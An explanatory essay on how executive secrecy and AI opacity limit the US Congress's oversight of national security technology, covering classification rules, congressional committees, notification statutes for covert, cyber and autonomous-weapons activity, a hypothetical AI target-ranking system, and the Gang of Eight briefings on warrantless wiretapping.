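# Executive secrecy and the limits of legislative oversight of national security technology

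## Why secret technology is hard for a legislature to oversee

Legislative oversight allows a parliament or congress to learn what the executive branch does, judge it and change it. Legislators approve the money that agencies spend and write the laws that bind them, so they need to know what the money buys and whether the agencies obey those laws. When an agency wants to hide its wrongdoing, a legislature is often the only outside body with the power to expose it.

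The US Congress has strong tools for overseeing secret technology. It can withhold money, pass statutes, investigate, hold hearings and delay the president's nominees, as Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) discuss in *The Double Black Box*, a podcast conversation about a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks. In the mid-1970s Congress used several of these tools at once. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies' secret activities and published a long report. Congress then passed new statutes, including the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which gave a special court oversight of much of the agencies' surveillance inside the United States.

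A legislator has to complete several steps in order to use the tools of oversight. She has to learn that a programme exists, receive a briefing on it, and get documents or other evidence to check the briefing, which is only the agency's own account. She then has to judge whether the programme works and whether it is lawful, and act on that judgment. A failure at an early step blocks the later ones. For example, she cannot request test results for a system she has never heard of.

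Legislators learn much of what they know about roads or farm subsidies from journalists, lobbyists, courts and angry constituents, but they have few such sources for secret programmes. Spending is also partly secret. The administration's request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2026 is public, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51* on that year's bill has a classified annex.

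### Who decides what is secret

In the United States, the executive branch decides what is classified, under rules that presidents wrote. Franklin D. Roosevelt issued the first classification order in March 1940, relying on a 1938 statute about the security of military installations and equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, nothing in that statute's history suggests that Congress expected such a system to follow. A 1951 order extended the power to classify to civilian agencies.

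The current rules date from December 2009, when Barack Obama signed the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if she holds the authority to do so, the government owns, produces or controls the information, and it falls into one of eight categories. She must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The expected damage sets the level:

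| Level | Expected effect of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

The categories of information that can be classified include weapons systems, intelligence methods and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that relate to national security. The last category easily covers what a military AI system can do and where it fails, which are the facts an overseer most wants to know.

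In fiscal 2024, 1,661 officials across 19 agencies had authority to make original classification decisions, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The report comes from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system. Far more people classify documents without that authority, because anyone who copies or summarises secret material must carry its marking into the new document.

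The order bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, they must leave it unclassified, although this rule creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Someone who already has lawful access to a document can challenge its marking, first inside the agency and then before an interagency appeals panel. The panel also hears appeals from members of the public who have asked for a document's release, and only the president can overturn its rulings. In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) put the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals. More than half were there because an agency had missed its deadline.

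Outsiders cannot easily measure how well these limits work. The Information Security Oversight Office itself wrote to the president of "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification". Its inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 documents they checked, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure reflects careless marking more than needless secrecy. The 9/11 Commission's interviews with the president, the vice president and senior officials are a clearer case of needless secrecy, because they remained classified more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's wishes. The Public Interest Declassification Board criticized this in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

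Congress has some say in these decisions. Some procedures for declassifying intelligence give Congress the final decision, while others give it to the president or the agency that produced the information (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The president also sets the standards for access, subject to any that Congress enacts. Congress has therefore chosen to leave some of the executive's control over secrets in place.

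### Clearances and the need to know

A security clearance is an agency's decision, usually after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information. It does not by itself give access to any particular file, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains. Under the White House order, a person also needs a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that her work requires the specific information. Most people with clearances therefore see only a small part of what is classified. In Deeks's example, a Justice Department lawyer on a case about nuclear secrets will have access to those secrets but not to information about a counter-terrorism operation elsewhere.

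Two kinds of material carry further restrictions. Sensitive Compartmented Information covers intelligence sources and methods, and special access programmes cover highly sensitive projects. Normally only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create a special access programme. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules cannot protect it.

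Members of Congress need no security clearance because the Constitution fixes the qualifications for their office and, by tradition, the executive treats them as trustworthy. Their aides do need one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a House member may have only two cleared personal aides, neither of whom may have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information. Senators may also have two, or three if they sit on certain committees such as Armed Services. House members, but not senators, swear an oath of secrecy.

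The need-to-know test still applies to legislators in practice, but Congress and the executive disagree about who decides whether a legislator meets it. According to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, congressional rules leave the decision to the congressional office concerned, while the executive leaves it to the agency where the information originated. The agency has the advantage because it holds the documents.

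### The committees

Congress concentrates its secret business in a few committees, and in two smaller groups for the most sensitive matters.

| Body | What it handles | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Intelligence agencies and covert action (activity meant to influence events abroad without the US role being apparent) | Committee members; in the House, the chair, consulting the senior minority member, decides on requests from others |
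| House and Senate armed services committees | The Department of Defense and military operations | In the House, any member who asks and has a need to know |
| Appropriations subcommittees | The money for defence, intelligence and foreign operations | Subcommittee members and cleared staff |
| Gang of Eight | Covert actions too sensitive for the full committees | Party leaders of both chambers and the top two members of each intelligence committee |
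| Four Corners | Other especially sensitive intelligence activities, by custom and not by statute | The top two members of each intelligence committee |

When another House member asks to see classified documents, the House intelligence committee can refuse, offer a briefing instead, or let the member read them without an aide or a notebook. It can also restrict access at the executive's request. Most of the 535 voting members of Congress therefore depend on a few dozen others to notice problems in secret programmes. Two sets of committees may oversee a system that serves both soldiers and intelligence analysts, with each seeing part of it.

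### What a trained model is, and why its outputs resist explanation

The AI systems that matter here are mostly neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. For example, a network that looks for vehicles in drone footage takes in each image as a grid of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called parameters, and adds up the results. It passes the sums through many more layers of similar arithmetic, then outputs a score, such as 0.87 for "truck".

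Engineers train software to recognise a truck instead of writing a rule for it. They start with parameters that are close to random, feed in images that people have labelled, and measure how wrong each answer is. An automatic procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the answers become useful.

When an ordinary program flags a traveller, an auditor can find the line of code that checked her name against a list, but a neural network has no such line. Someone with full access can copy every parameter and replay the calculation exactly, and still be unable to say why the network classified a truck as a missile launcher. Alan Rozenshtein, also a law professor, told Deeks that nobody can point to one "neuron" that stands for "terrorist", because what the system has learned is spread across the whole network. This difficulty,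 called AI opacity, remains even when the system is no longer secret.

Researchers in a field called interpretability are trying to trace how neural networks reach their answers. Deeks expects their work to help but not to solve the problem fully. She understands, though she stresses that she is not a computer scientist, that systems become less effective as they become more explainable, a trade-off that some computer scientists dispute. Asking a system for its reasons is also unreliable. A model that writes text will readily produce an explanation, but the explanation comes from the same process as the answer, and Rozenshtein and colleagues warn that it may be made up. Rozenshtein points out that people invent reasons too. Deeks replies that Congress can keep questioning a Treasury secretary until it can check the answers against one another, which may be harder to do with a machine.

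In one respect, a model is easier to examine than a secretary, because testers can run it on thousands of altered images and count its mistakes. Even when the model's opacity hides why it erred in a given case, testers can measure how often it errs if they have the model and realistic test data.

Opacity is often confused with a separate obstacle, the failure to share information. Patel (2025) notes in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, that government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially when a private contractor trained it. In such cases, someone may well know the answer but not have handed it over, a problem that a contract or statute could fix.

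### Where agencies use AI

Any public list of the agencies that use AI for national security is partial. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, an essay that preceded the book, Deeks names the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The best-known military use is target identification. The Pentagon applied computer vision to thousands of hours of drone footage to find threatening activity and, ultimately, possible targets. Its Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, now combines many data sources and uses AI to help find and rank targets.

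Intelligence agencies use AI to analyse what they collect. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security use facial recognition and social media monitoring, which Patel singles out because they directly affect Americans' constitutional rights. Deeks chose cyber operations for her main case study. She expected autonomous tools to appear there early and thought they would show how quickly Congress can lose its role in a decision to use force. Two countries' automated tools could clash and escalate towards armed conflict without anyone deciding that they should.

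The standards used to assess a technology can also be secret. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine the most advanced commercial AI models for up to a month before release (Magnolia Tribune, *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, 2026). The process for benchmarking the models' cyber abilities is classified, and the NSA determines which models the scheme covers (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). A legislator without access to classified information could therefore learn that a model had crossed the threshold without knowing what the threshold was.

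### The double black box

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks 2025) argues that AI opacity and national security secrecy together create a worse problem than either alone, because outsiders cannot see the system and the insiders who can see it cannot fully explain it. Deeks teaches at the University of Virginia and was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021–22 (Miller Center, *The Double Black Box*). She judges the result against four values she thinks people of different politics can agree on: that government acts lawfully and competently, justifies its decisions, and answers for them.

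Congress's reliance on the executive for information weakens its oversight. Its members may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, whether it contributed to civilian deaths, or whether AI tools produced a key intelligence report. They may not even know which incidents to investigate. Deeks's main remedy is a statute modelled on the covert action law, which would require presidential approval for high-risk uses of AI and notice to Congress.

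*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports on a talk in which Deeks said that courts have to wait for someone to bring a case and then tend to defer to the executive on national security. Deeks expects little from them, though she thinks the surveillance court could press the government when it offers AI output as evidence.

Government lawyers also lose influence because agencies buy many tools ready-made, so legal advice can arrive after the important design choices. Those choices involve more legal interpretation than they appear to. Deeks cites an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues had 52 programmers, in three groups, turn a speed limit into code. Applied to the same drivers, the three versions issued very different numbers of tickets, partly because the groups disagreed about when a second offence counted separately. The laws of war are much less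 precise than a speed limit. Deeks also suspects that power will shift from agencies such as State and Justice to the Pentagon and the CIA, but says she has no direct evidence for this hypothesis.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, have better access than any outsider. But when an algorithm makes a mistake, they still have to decide who is at fault, which could include the commander, the programmer, the contractor or whoever approved the purchase.

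It is debatable how much of this is specific to AI. According to the Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*, Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman asked at a panel on the book whether a generally accurate AI system differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. He also said that intelligence officials now had to give the president the intelligence he wanted or be fired, which would weaken internal checks even without AI. Deeks says that many of her concerns would remain even with better explanations of AI. She also concedes that Congress may have little interest in oversight because both parties want to beat China.

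Secrecy, AI opacity and legislators' own choices could each account for much of the gap between what Congress is meant to check and what it does check, and the evidence for each should look different. If secrecy is the main cause, oversight should have failed in much the same way on older secret programmes without AI, and wider access should improve it. If the cause is opacity, people with full access should still be unable to answer the questions an overseer would ask. If the cause is legislators' choices, the record should include briefings they skipped, documents they never requested and powers they left unused. How much each cause contributes is an empirical question, and the choice of remedy depends on the answer. A law that forces disclosure, for example, would do little for a legislator who already has the documents and does not read them.

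## Finding out that a programme exists

Congress relies mainly on notification duties to learn of secret programmes. These laws require the executive to tell certain legislators about a defined kind of activity, usually by a deadline. Congress has written them one at a time over half a century, often after a scandal or a war, so intelligence operations, raids, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons each have their own rule. Each rule has a trigger, the event that obliges officials to report, and the use of AI is not in itself a trigger under any of the rules below. In the table, "defence committees" means the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

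| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipients | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activities (50 U.S.C. 3091–3092) | Any intelligence activity, including significant planned ones; any illegal one | No fixed date; illegal activity promptly | Intelligence committees | Officials may hold back detail to protect sources and methods |
| Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093) | The president approves a covert action or significantly changes one | Before the action starts | Intelligence committees | The president may tell only the Gang of Eight, or report late; traditional military activities do not count |
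| Special access programmes (10 U.S.C. 119) | The Pentagon plans to start one | 30 days before the start | Defence committees | The secretary may confine details in related reports to committee leaders |
| Sensitive military operations (10 U.S.C. 130f) | A lethal or capture operation against specific people, an act of self-defence, or a rescue from hostile forces | 48 hours after | Defence committees | No geographical exceptions since 2021 |
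| Sensitive cyber operations (10 U.S.C. 395) | A cyber operation against a foreign country or terrorist group that carries medium or high risk | 48 hours after | Defence committees | Covert action; agreed exercises; opponents in an openly acknowledged conflict |
| War Powers Resolution (50 U.S.C. 1543) | The president sends forces into hostilities, or forces equipped for combat into a foreign country | 48 hours after | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate | Some deployments solely for supply, repair, replacement or training |
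| Autonomous weapons report (2025 defence authorisation act) | The Pentagon approves, refuses, reviews or exempts a lethal autonomous weapon | Yearly, from December 2025 to December 2029 | Defence committees | Systems that need no review under the Pentagon's own directive |
| Autonomous weapons waivers (2026 defence authorisation act) | The Pentagon waives a requirement of that directive | 30 days after | Defence committees | None, but details may go in a classified annex |

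### Intelligence activities and covert action

The broadest reporting duty requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the current text, officials cannot withhold information on the ground that sharing it with the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure. However, an activity can start without the committees' approval, and officials judge for themselves which plans are significant enough to report in advance.

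The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to make a written finding, before a covert action begins, that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency with a significant role and state whether the government expects to use people outside it. It cannot authorise anything illegal or approve an action that has already happened. In an emergency the president may decide before the finding is written, but staff must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.

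The president must report a covert action finding to the intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances he may limit the report to the Gang of Eight congressional leaders. He must give them written reasons and, within 180 days, either open the finding to the full committees or justify the restriction again. The other committee members learn that a finding exists and receive a general description of it. The president may also begin the action without notifying anyone in Congress, as long as he later informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay.

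The law already allowed late notice in the 1980s, and the Iran–Contra affair showed how long the delay could be. On 17 January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding authorising the secret transfer of missiles to Iran. The administration did not tell the intelligence committees, and Congress found out that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported on the dealings. It then emerged that officials had sent profits from the arms sales to the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua, when Congress had cut off military aid to them.

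Senators had tried to prevent this kind of surprise through an informal understanding between the Senate intelligence committee and William Casey, the director of central intelligence, about how he would report covert actions (Congressional Research Service, 2006). In 1986, reportedly several months after Reagan signed the Iran finding, Casey and the committee's leaders added a promise of prior notice whenever an ongoing operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time. The senators could not detect the omission, because they would also have received no notice if there had been nothing to report.

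In 1991 Congress rewrote the covert action law to require written findings, ban retroactive ones and make presidents disclose their use of third parties, but it kept the clause on "timely" notice. George H. W. Bush said he expected any delay in notice to last a few days but reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. In 2010 Congress added the 180-day review and the general description for members outside the Gang of Eight.

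Spending law now helps enforce the covert action rule. Agencies may not spend anything on a covert action without a presidential finding, and they may use funds from outside the budget, such as the proceeds of an arms sale, only for activities that they report to Congress. An official who hides an operation from Congress therefore breaks spending law as well as the duty to inform. But Congress would still need a leak, a witness or an odd entry in the accounts to discover the operation.

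### Secret operations under military command

A secret operation abroad needs no presidential finding if it counts as a traditional military activity. The legal definition of covert action excludes "traditional diplomatic or military activities" and routine support for them, but the statute does not define "traditional". If the CIA secretly disables a foreign radar station, the president must sign a finding and the intelligence committees must be told beforehand. If a military commander does the same, the operation may need neither a finding nor prior notice, and any notice would go to different committees afterwards.

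Congress widened this exemption for cyber operations in 2018, when it classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. In return, under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must cover these operations in a quarterly briefing to the defence committees. A notice within 48 hours is also due for the riskier ones. That duty, in another section of the U.S. Code, applies when the Pentagon makes a medium or high estimate of one of several risks:

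- collateral effects
- gain or loss of intelligence
- political retaliation
- detection when the operation is supposed to stay hidden

The Pentagon makes these estimates itself, so an optimistic planner can keep an operation below the reporting threshold. The secretary can choose to report a low-risk operation anyway. The duty to report does not apply in an open war, because it covers only countries and groups that the United States is not fighting or has not publicly acknowledged fighting. A neighbouring section requires notice within 48 hours of using an approved cyber capability as a weapon, even in an open war. Neither section covers covert actions, which fall under the finding rule.

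In August 2018 Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), a classified directive on offensive cyber operations. It replaced Obama-era rules and let the defence secretary approve more operations without a long review by other agencies. The White House did not give Congress a copy, although members of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee asked for one. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020 then required the president to give Congress every national security presidential memorandum on the Pentagon's cyber operations within 30 days.

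Until then, the defence committees had a right to hear about individual cyber operations but had not seen the rules under which officials approved them. The executive did not have to tell them about the directive, because it was a policy and not an operation. Congress could demand it by name only because the press had already reported that it existed.

The duty to report sensitive military operations began in 2013 but left out America's main wars until December 2021. According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code, it first excluded operations inside a "theater of major hostilities" and later, from 2018, those in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. Congress removed the last geographical exception a few months after American troops left Afghanistan. The duty now covers any lethal or capture operation against specific individuals, including one that a foreign partner carries out in coordination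 with American forces. A strike on a building or a missile launcher does not meet that part of the definition unless it is aimed at particular people, though it may count as self-defence.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 governs the use of force rather than secrecy. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the fighting. In 2011 the Obama administration reported the start of its air campaign in Libya but later argued that the 60-day limit did not apply. It reasoned that the operation no longer amounted to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little risk. Remote weapons and software reduce that risk further, so the same reasoning could take more operations outside the resolution.

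### Special access programmes and autonomous weapons

Special access programmes are a different problem, because Congress needs to know about a weapon or sensor long before anyone uses it. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon cannot start such a programme until it has notified the defence committees and waited 30 days. The law also required two yearly reports. One justified each new programme and identified existing ones with a similar technology or mission. The other described every programme, including its milestones, past spending and expected cost.

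A 2016 law ended both yearly reports on 31 December 2021, according to the notes to the August 2025 edition of the Code. The 30-day notice is still required, but it comes only once. A legislator who joins a committee five years later has missed it, and without the yearly reports she has no regular list to catch up from.

The defence secretary could withhold information from the reports if including it would harm national security, but had to give it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The Pentagon calls these programmes "waived". According to a 2012 summary by the Federation of American Scientists, an Air Force instruction gave members of the defence committees access to every special access programme except the waived ones. As worded, the waiver power covers only the reports, so the full committees should still get the 30-day notice that a waived programme is about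 to start. The Air Force instruction suggests that they may not.

Congress has since closed some gaps. Under the U.S. Code, the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence may not reduce the defence committees' access to classified programmes below its level when the 2022 defence authorisation act became law. Another provision of the Code requires parts of the government not covered by the older reporting laws to notify congressional leaders 30 days before starting a secret programme, and bars them from spending money on it until they have briefed those leaders.

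For autonomous weapons, Congress tied its reporting requirement to an existing Pentagon review. A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that, after the Pentagon updated the directive, officials said little in public about which weapons had been reviewed or with what result. Congress responded in the 2025 defence authorisation act by requiring a yearly report on which lethal autonomous weapons officials have approved, refused, exempted from review or still have under review (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, in the AGORA database of AI laws). The first report was due by the end of 2025.

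A year later Congress required faster notice of waivers. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the defence secretary must report any waiver of the directive within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The yearly report must now also cover legal reviews. The notice and the yearly report must both be unclassified, though they may have a classified annex. These duties are unusual because legislators outside the defence committees could read at least the main text.

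The executive can still change what these duties cover, because it writes the directive they refer to. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The statutes apply to any successor document, but if a new version exempted a class of weapon from review, that class would drop out of the yearly lists without any change in the law.

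### The budget as a second source

Congress can also discover a programme through its budget. An intelligence agency may generally spend money on an activity only if Congress specifically authorised it, and must notify the committees to move funds from another activity. Appropriations staff who see a budget line grow from $20 million to $200 million can ask why, even if Congress has received no notice of the programme. An official who wants to hide a programme therefore has to hide its money too, usually inside a larger, more routine budget line.

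This method works only if the Pentagon accounts for its spending, which became a matter of dispute in 2026. A Republican budget law of July 2025 gave the Department of Defense about $150 billion on top of its ordinary funding and required a detailed spending plan within 45 days. The Pentagon missed the deadline. It later sent the armed services committees a fully classified plan for roughly $90 billion, but none for the other $60 billion. Military.com's *Congress Wants Answers From Pentagon on Classified $60 Billion Defense Budget* reported that ten minority members of the Senate Budget Committee wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking for answers by 20 February 2026.

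The headline's figure of $60 billion in classified spending is misleading, because the secret plan was for the other $90 billion. The senators objected that defence spending plans had not been fully classified even at the height of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that items such as barracks repairs could hardly be sensitive. They also asked whether any classified programme was receiving money from the law, although the law had not funded specific ones. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department would reply by the deadline.

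Mickey Addison, a retired Air Force colonel, offered a more charitable reading in MyBaseGuide's *Budget Committee Senators Request Details on Classified DoD Budget Submittal*. He pointed out that only the minority had signed the letter, whereas major budget inquiries usually come from both parties. He also thought that a partial plan might reflect programmes still in development, security reviews or ordinary delay. These are fair reasons not to assume wrongdoing. But a missing plan makes an unknown programme harder to detect than a classified plan does, because cleared staff can notice an unfamiliar entry in a classified plan but cannot examine one that the Pentagon has not sent.

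AI software is harder to find in a budget than a ship or a satellite. It can run on computers that an agency already owns, and a contractor can add a new function under an existing contract. The cost may barely change when a tool that sorted drone footage begins to recommend targets.

### A target-ranking system and the triggers

An invented example shows how the duties would apply to a modern AI system. Suppose that in a war the United States openly acknowledges, a military command uses software to combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages. Every ten minutes the software produces a new ranked list of possible targets, which may be vehicles, buildings or people. Officers choose from the list and order the strikes. Each month the contractor replaces the model with a retrained version.

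| Event | Does a duty apply? |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon buys the software as an ordinary programme | No, though the cost should appear somewhere in the budget |
| The Pentagon puts it in a special access programme | Yes, 30 days before the programme starts |
| The command switches it on | No; the War Powers Resolution concerns sending forces, and those forces are already there |
| The software produces a new ranking | No |
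| The contractor installs a retrained model | No |
| Forces kill a specific person from the list | Yes, within 48 hours, as a sensitive military operation |
| Forces destroy an empty building from the list | Only if the strike counts as self-defence |
| Officers use the list to choose a computer network to attack | As a sensitive cyber operation, no, because the war is openly acknowledged; as the use of a cyber weapon, yes, within 48 hours |
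| The CIA uses the software in a covert action | The action needs a finding and prior notice, but the software does not need its own |
| The Pentagon lets it select and strike targets without an officer's choice | Probably, in the yearly autonomous weapons report; also within 30 days if officials waive a requirement |

At one list every ten minutes, the software would produce 52,560 lists in a year, and the command would use 12 versions of the model in that time. If the software stayed outside the special access system and officers kept making the final choice, none of those lists or versions would require a notice to Congress. The defence committees would be notified of strikes on particular people, but the statute does not require the Pentagon to mention that software suggested the target.

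If the March version of the model started to mistake ambulances for military trucks, any notice a committee received of an April strike would be the same kind as for a February one. To see a pattern, its staff would need to know that the software existed, which version was running on each date, and which strikes began as entries on the software's list.

Officers who approve 50 targets in an hour may contribute little judgment of their own, but as long as they make the choice, the system is unlikely to count as an autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon made the small design change of removing that approval step, Congress would gain a right to hear about the system.

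### Why event-based duties miss continuous software

Most notification duties are designed for activities that start and finish. Notice of a sensitive military operation is due within 48 hours after the operation, and notice of a special access programme is due 30 days before it starts. Patel objects on this ground to extending the covert action and war powers models to AI. She writes that those models presume "a discrete set of identifiable actions", whereas a system that supports battlefield command may run all day and night. Congress would have to decide which AI-assisted decisions or incidents merit a notice.

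It is difficult to decide which events should require a notice to the committees. A notice for every ranking in the example would produce 52,560 reports a year, more than staff could read. A single notice when the command first switched on the software would describe a model that the contractor replaced a month later. A notice for each new version would mean 12 reports a year, which staff could read, but a military with hundreds of AI systems would produce thousands, many of them recording changes that made no practical difference.

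This difficulty is older than AI, since a covert action can also last for years. Congress dealt with it by requiring notice of any "significant change" or "significant undertaking" after the first finding. In deciding whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider factors including the risk of loss of life, the need for wider legal authority, the cost and the possible damage to diplomatic relations. A law could apply the same approach to other long-running activities, including software.

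The approach works less well for AI, because a model's behaviour can change while the authority, budget and mission stay the same. An update may lower the overall error rate but raise it for one kind of vehicle or one region, and the officials responsible may not know this until they test for it. Several updates, each too minor to report, could also add up to a system very different from the one Congress first heard about. The "loss of life" factor might cover some updates to targeting software, but only if someone has measured how the new version differs from the old one.

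Incident reporting avoids some of this because it starts from harm rather than technical change. The fiscal 2027 defence bill that the House passed in July 2026 would create a programme to identify and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Such a programme could record the ambulance error only if someone noticed it and connected the strikes with the model.

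### The 2024 inventories

An inventory can cover software that runs continuously because it lists systems in use and does not depend on an event. In October 2024 Joe Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. Its companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), banned some uses of AI by national security agencies and labelled others "high-impact" because of their risks to safety, rights or national security. Agencies had to list their high-impact uses every year. An overseer would hope to find systems like the target-ranking software in the example on that list.

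Congress had no right to these inventories. Agencies reported them to the president's national security adviser, and Patel noted that nothing required their publication. The officials who oversaw AI in each agency also had to report yearly to its head, with an unclassified version for the public as far as practicable. Patel proposed that Congress require unclassified summaries of the inventories. She pointed out that agencies such as the FBI already disclosed some of their AI uses under separate rules for systems outside national security.

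On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded the earlier memorandum, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the new memorandum for having no equivalent list of banned and high-impact uses or minimum safeguards. NSPM-11 keeps agency heads and commanders accountable for respecting the law and civil liberties and calls for testing of AI systems, but it does not itself require an inventory.

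Inventories could return in another form. NSPM-11 ordered officials to write a new policy within 90 days on the use of AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, and those rules require inventories. A further annex to the memorandum is to be classified. NSPM-11 also requires a report on exceptions for contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, but that report goes to two of the president's advisers, not to Congress.

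## Getting legislators and their staff briefed

A notification duty gives legislators a right to learn that an activity exists. To learn how it works, they usually need a closed briefing, where officials describe the activity and answer questions. An ordinary classified briefing is open to a whole committee and its cleared staff, some of whom have followed the subject for years and know which answers to doubt. For the most sensitive activities, officials brief only a few leaders, often without staff.

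### How a restricted briefing works

The eight party and intelligence committee leaders in the Gang of Eight make up 1.5% of the 535 voting members of Congress, though the president may invite other congressional leaders. Cumming's Congressional Research Service report *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2010) notes that the two committee chairs must receive a signed copy of the finding. The law does not require that the other six receive one.

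Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to George W. Bush in January 2006 that participants in these briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers, or discuss the briefing even with other members of their own committee. The statute contains none of these conditions. Its sponsors in 1980 expected the eight leaders to decide when the full committees should hear about an operation, and the committees to write procedures for this, but the committees' rules did not cover it. According to Harman, the procedures in use existed because the executive insisted on them.

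Officials typically brief only the Four Corners, also called the Gang of Four, on especially sensitive activities other than covert action, mainly intelligence collection. These briefings are generally oral, and the committees' rules do not mention them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications*. Silvestre Reyes, a Democrat who chaired the House committee during part of the Bush administration, said he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to these sessions. "We were at a huge disadvantage," he said, because the administration and the agencies "called the shots".

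Committee leaders have more freedom to share what they learn than these accounts suggest. The Congressional Research Service found no statute that clearly stops them from telling the rest of their committee. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee under Jimmy Carter, agreed with his Republican counterpart, Barry Goldwater, to keep some matters between them and take others to the full committee. But a leader who ignores the executive's conditions risks being told less in the future.

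Similar limits apply to special access programmes. Under 2012 Air Force rules summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, a member outside the defence committees could learn about an ordinary special access programme only if the Pentagon agreed after consulting the committees' leaders, and could not learn about a waived programme at all.

The eight leaders cannot veto a covert action, but they can object in private and try to cut off the money. The CIA usually pays for the first stage of an operation from a reserve fund, which Congress refills each year. Cumming points out that to block the refill, the leaders would need to persuade committees that do not know about the operation, so they would first have to disclose it.

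### The warrantless wiretapping programme

In October 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, Bush authorised the NSA to intercept communications without the warrants that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally required. The programme covered phone calls, emails and text messages of people inside the United States when the NSA believed another party was abroad, according to *NSA warrantless surveillance (2001–07)*, an archived Wikipedia article. Inspectors general from five agencies reported in 2009 that the spying had started before the Justice Department lawyer John Yoo issued a formal legal opinion on it (summarised in Leopold, 2009).

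The administration at first told only the Gang of Four. Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became his party's senior member on the Senate intelligence committee in January 2003 but did not receive a briefing until 17 July. According to Talking Points Memo, he heard a brief description and could not discuss it with his staff or other senators on the committee.

Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day, by hand because he could not tell even a typist about the meeting (the Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter*). "As you know, I am neither a technician nor an attorney," he wrote. He felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities" (OODA Loop's *Democrats Say They Never OK'd Wiretapping*). He kept a sealed copy. The digital rights group EFF quotes the journalist James Risen, whose book *State of War* reported no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

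The programme became public in December 2005, when Risen and Eric Lichtblau described it in The New York Times. Bush and his advisers suggested that Congress had vetted it in a series of briefings. Some Democrats answered that they had never approved it, and Rockefeller released his letter as proof that he had objected early (UPI (2005)). Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, called himself "puzzled" by the letter. He disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned at the time or powerless to act, according to The Washington Times (2005).

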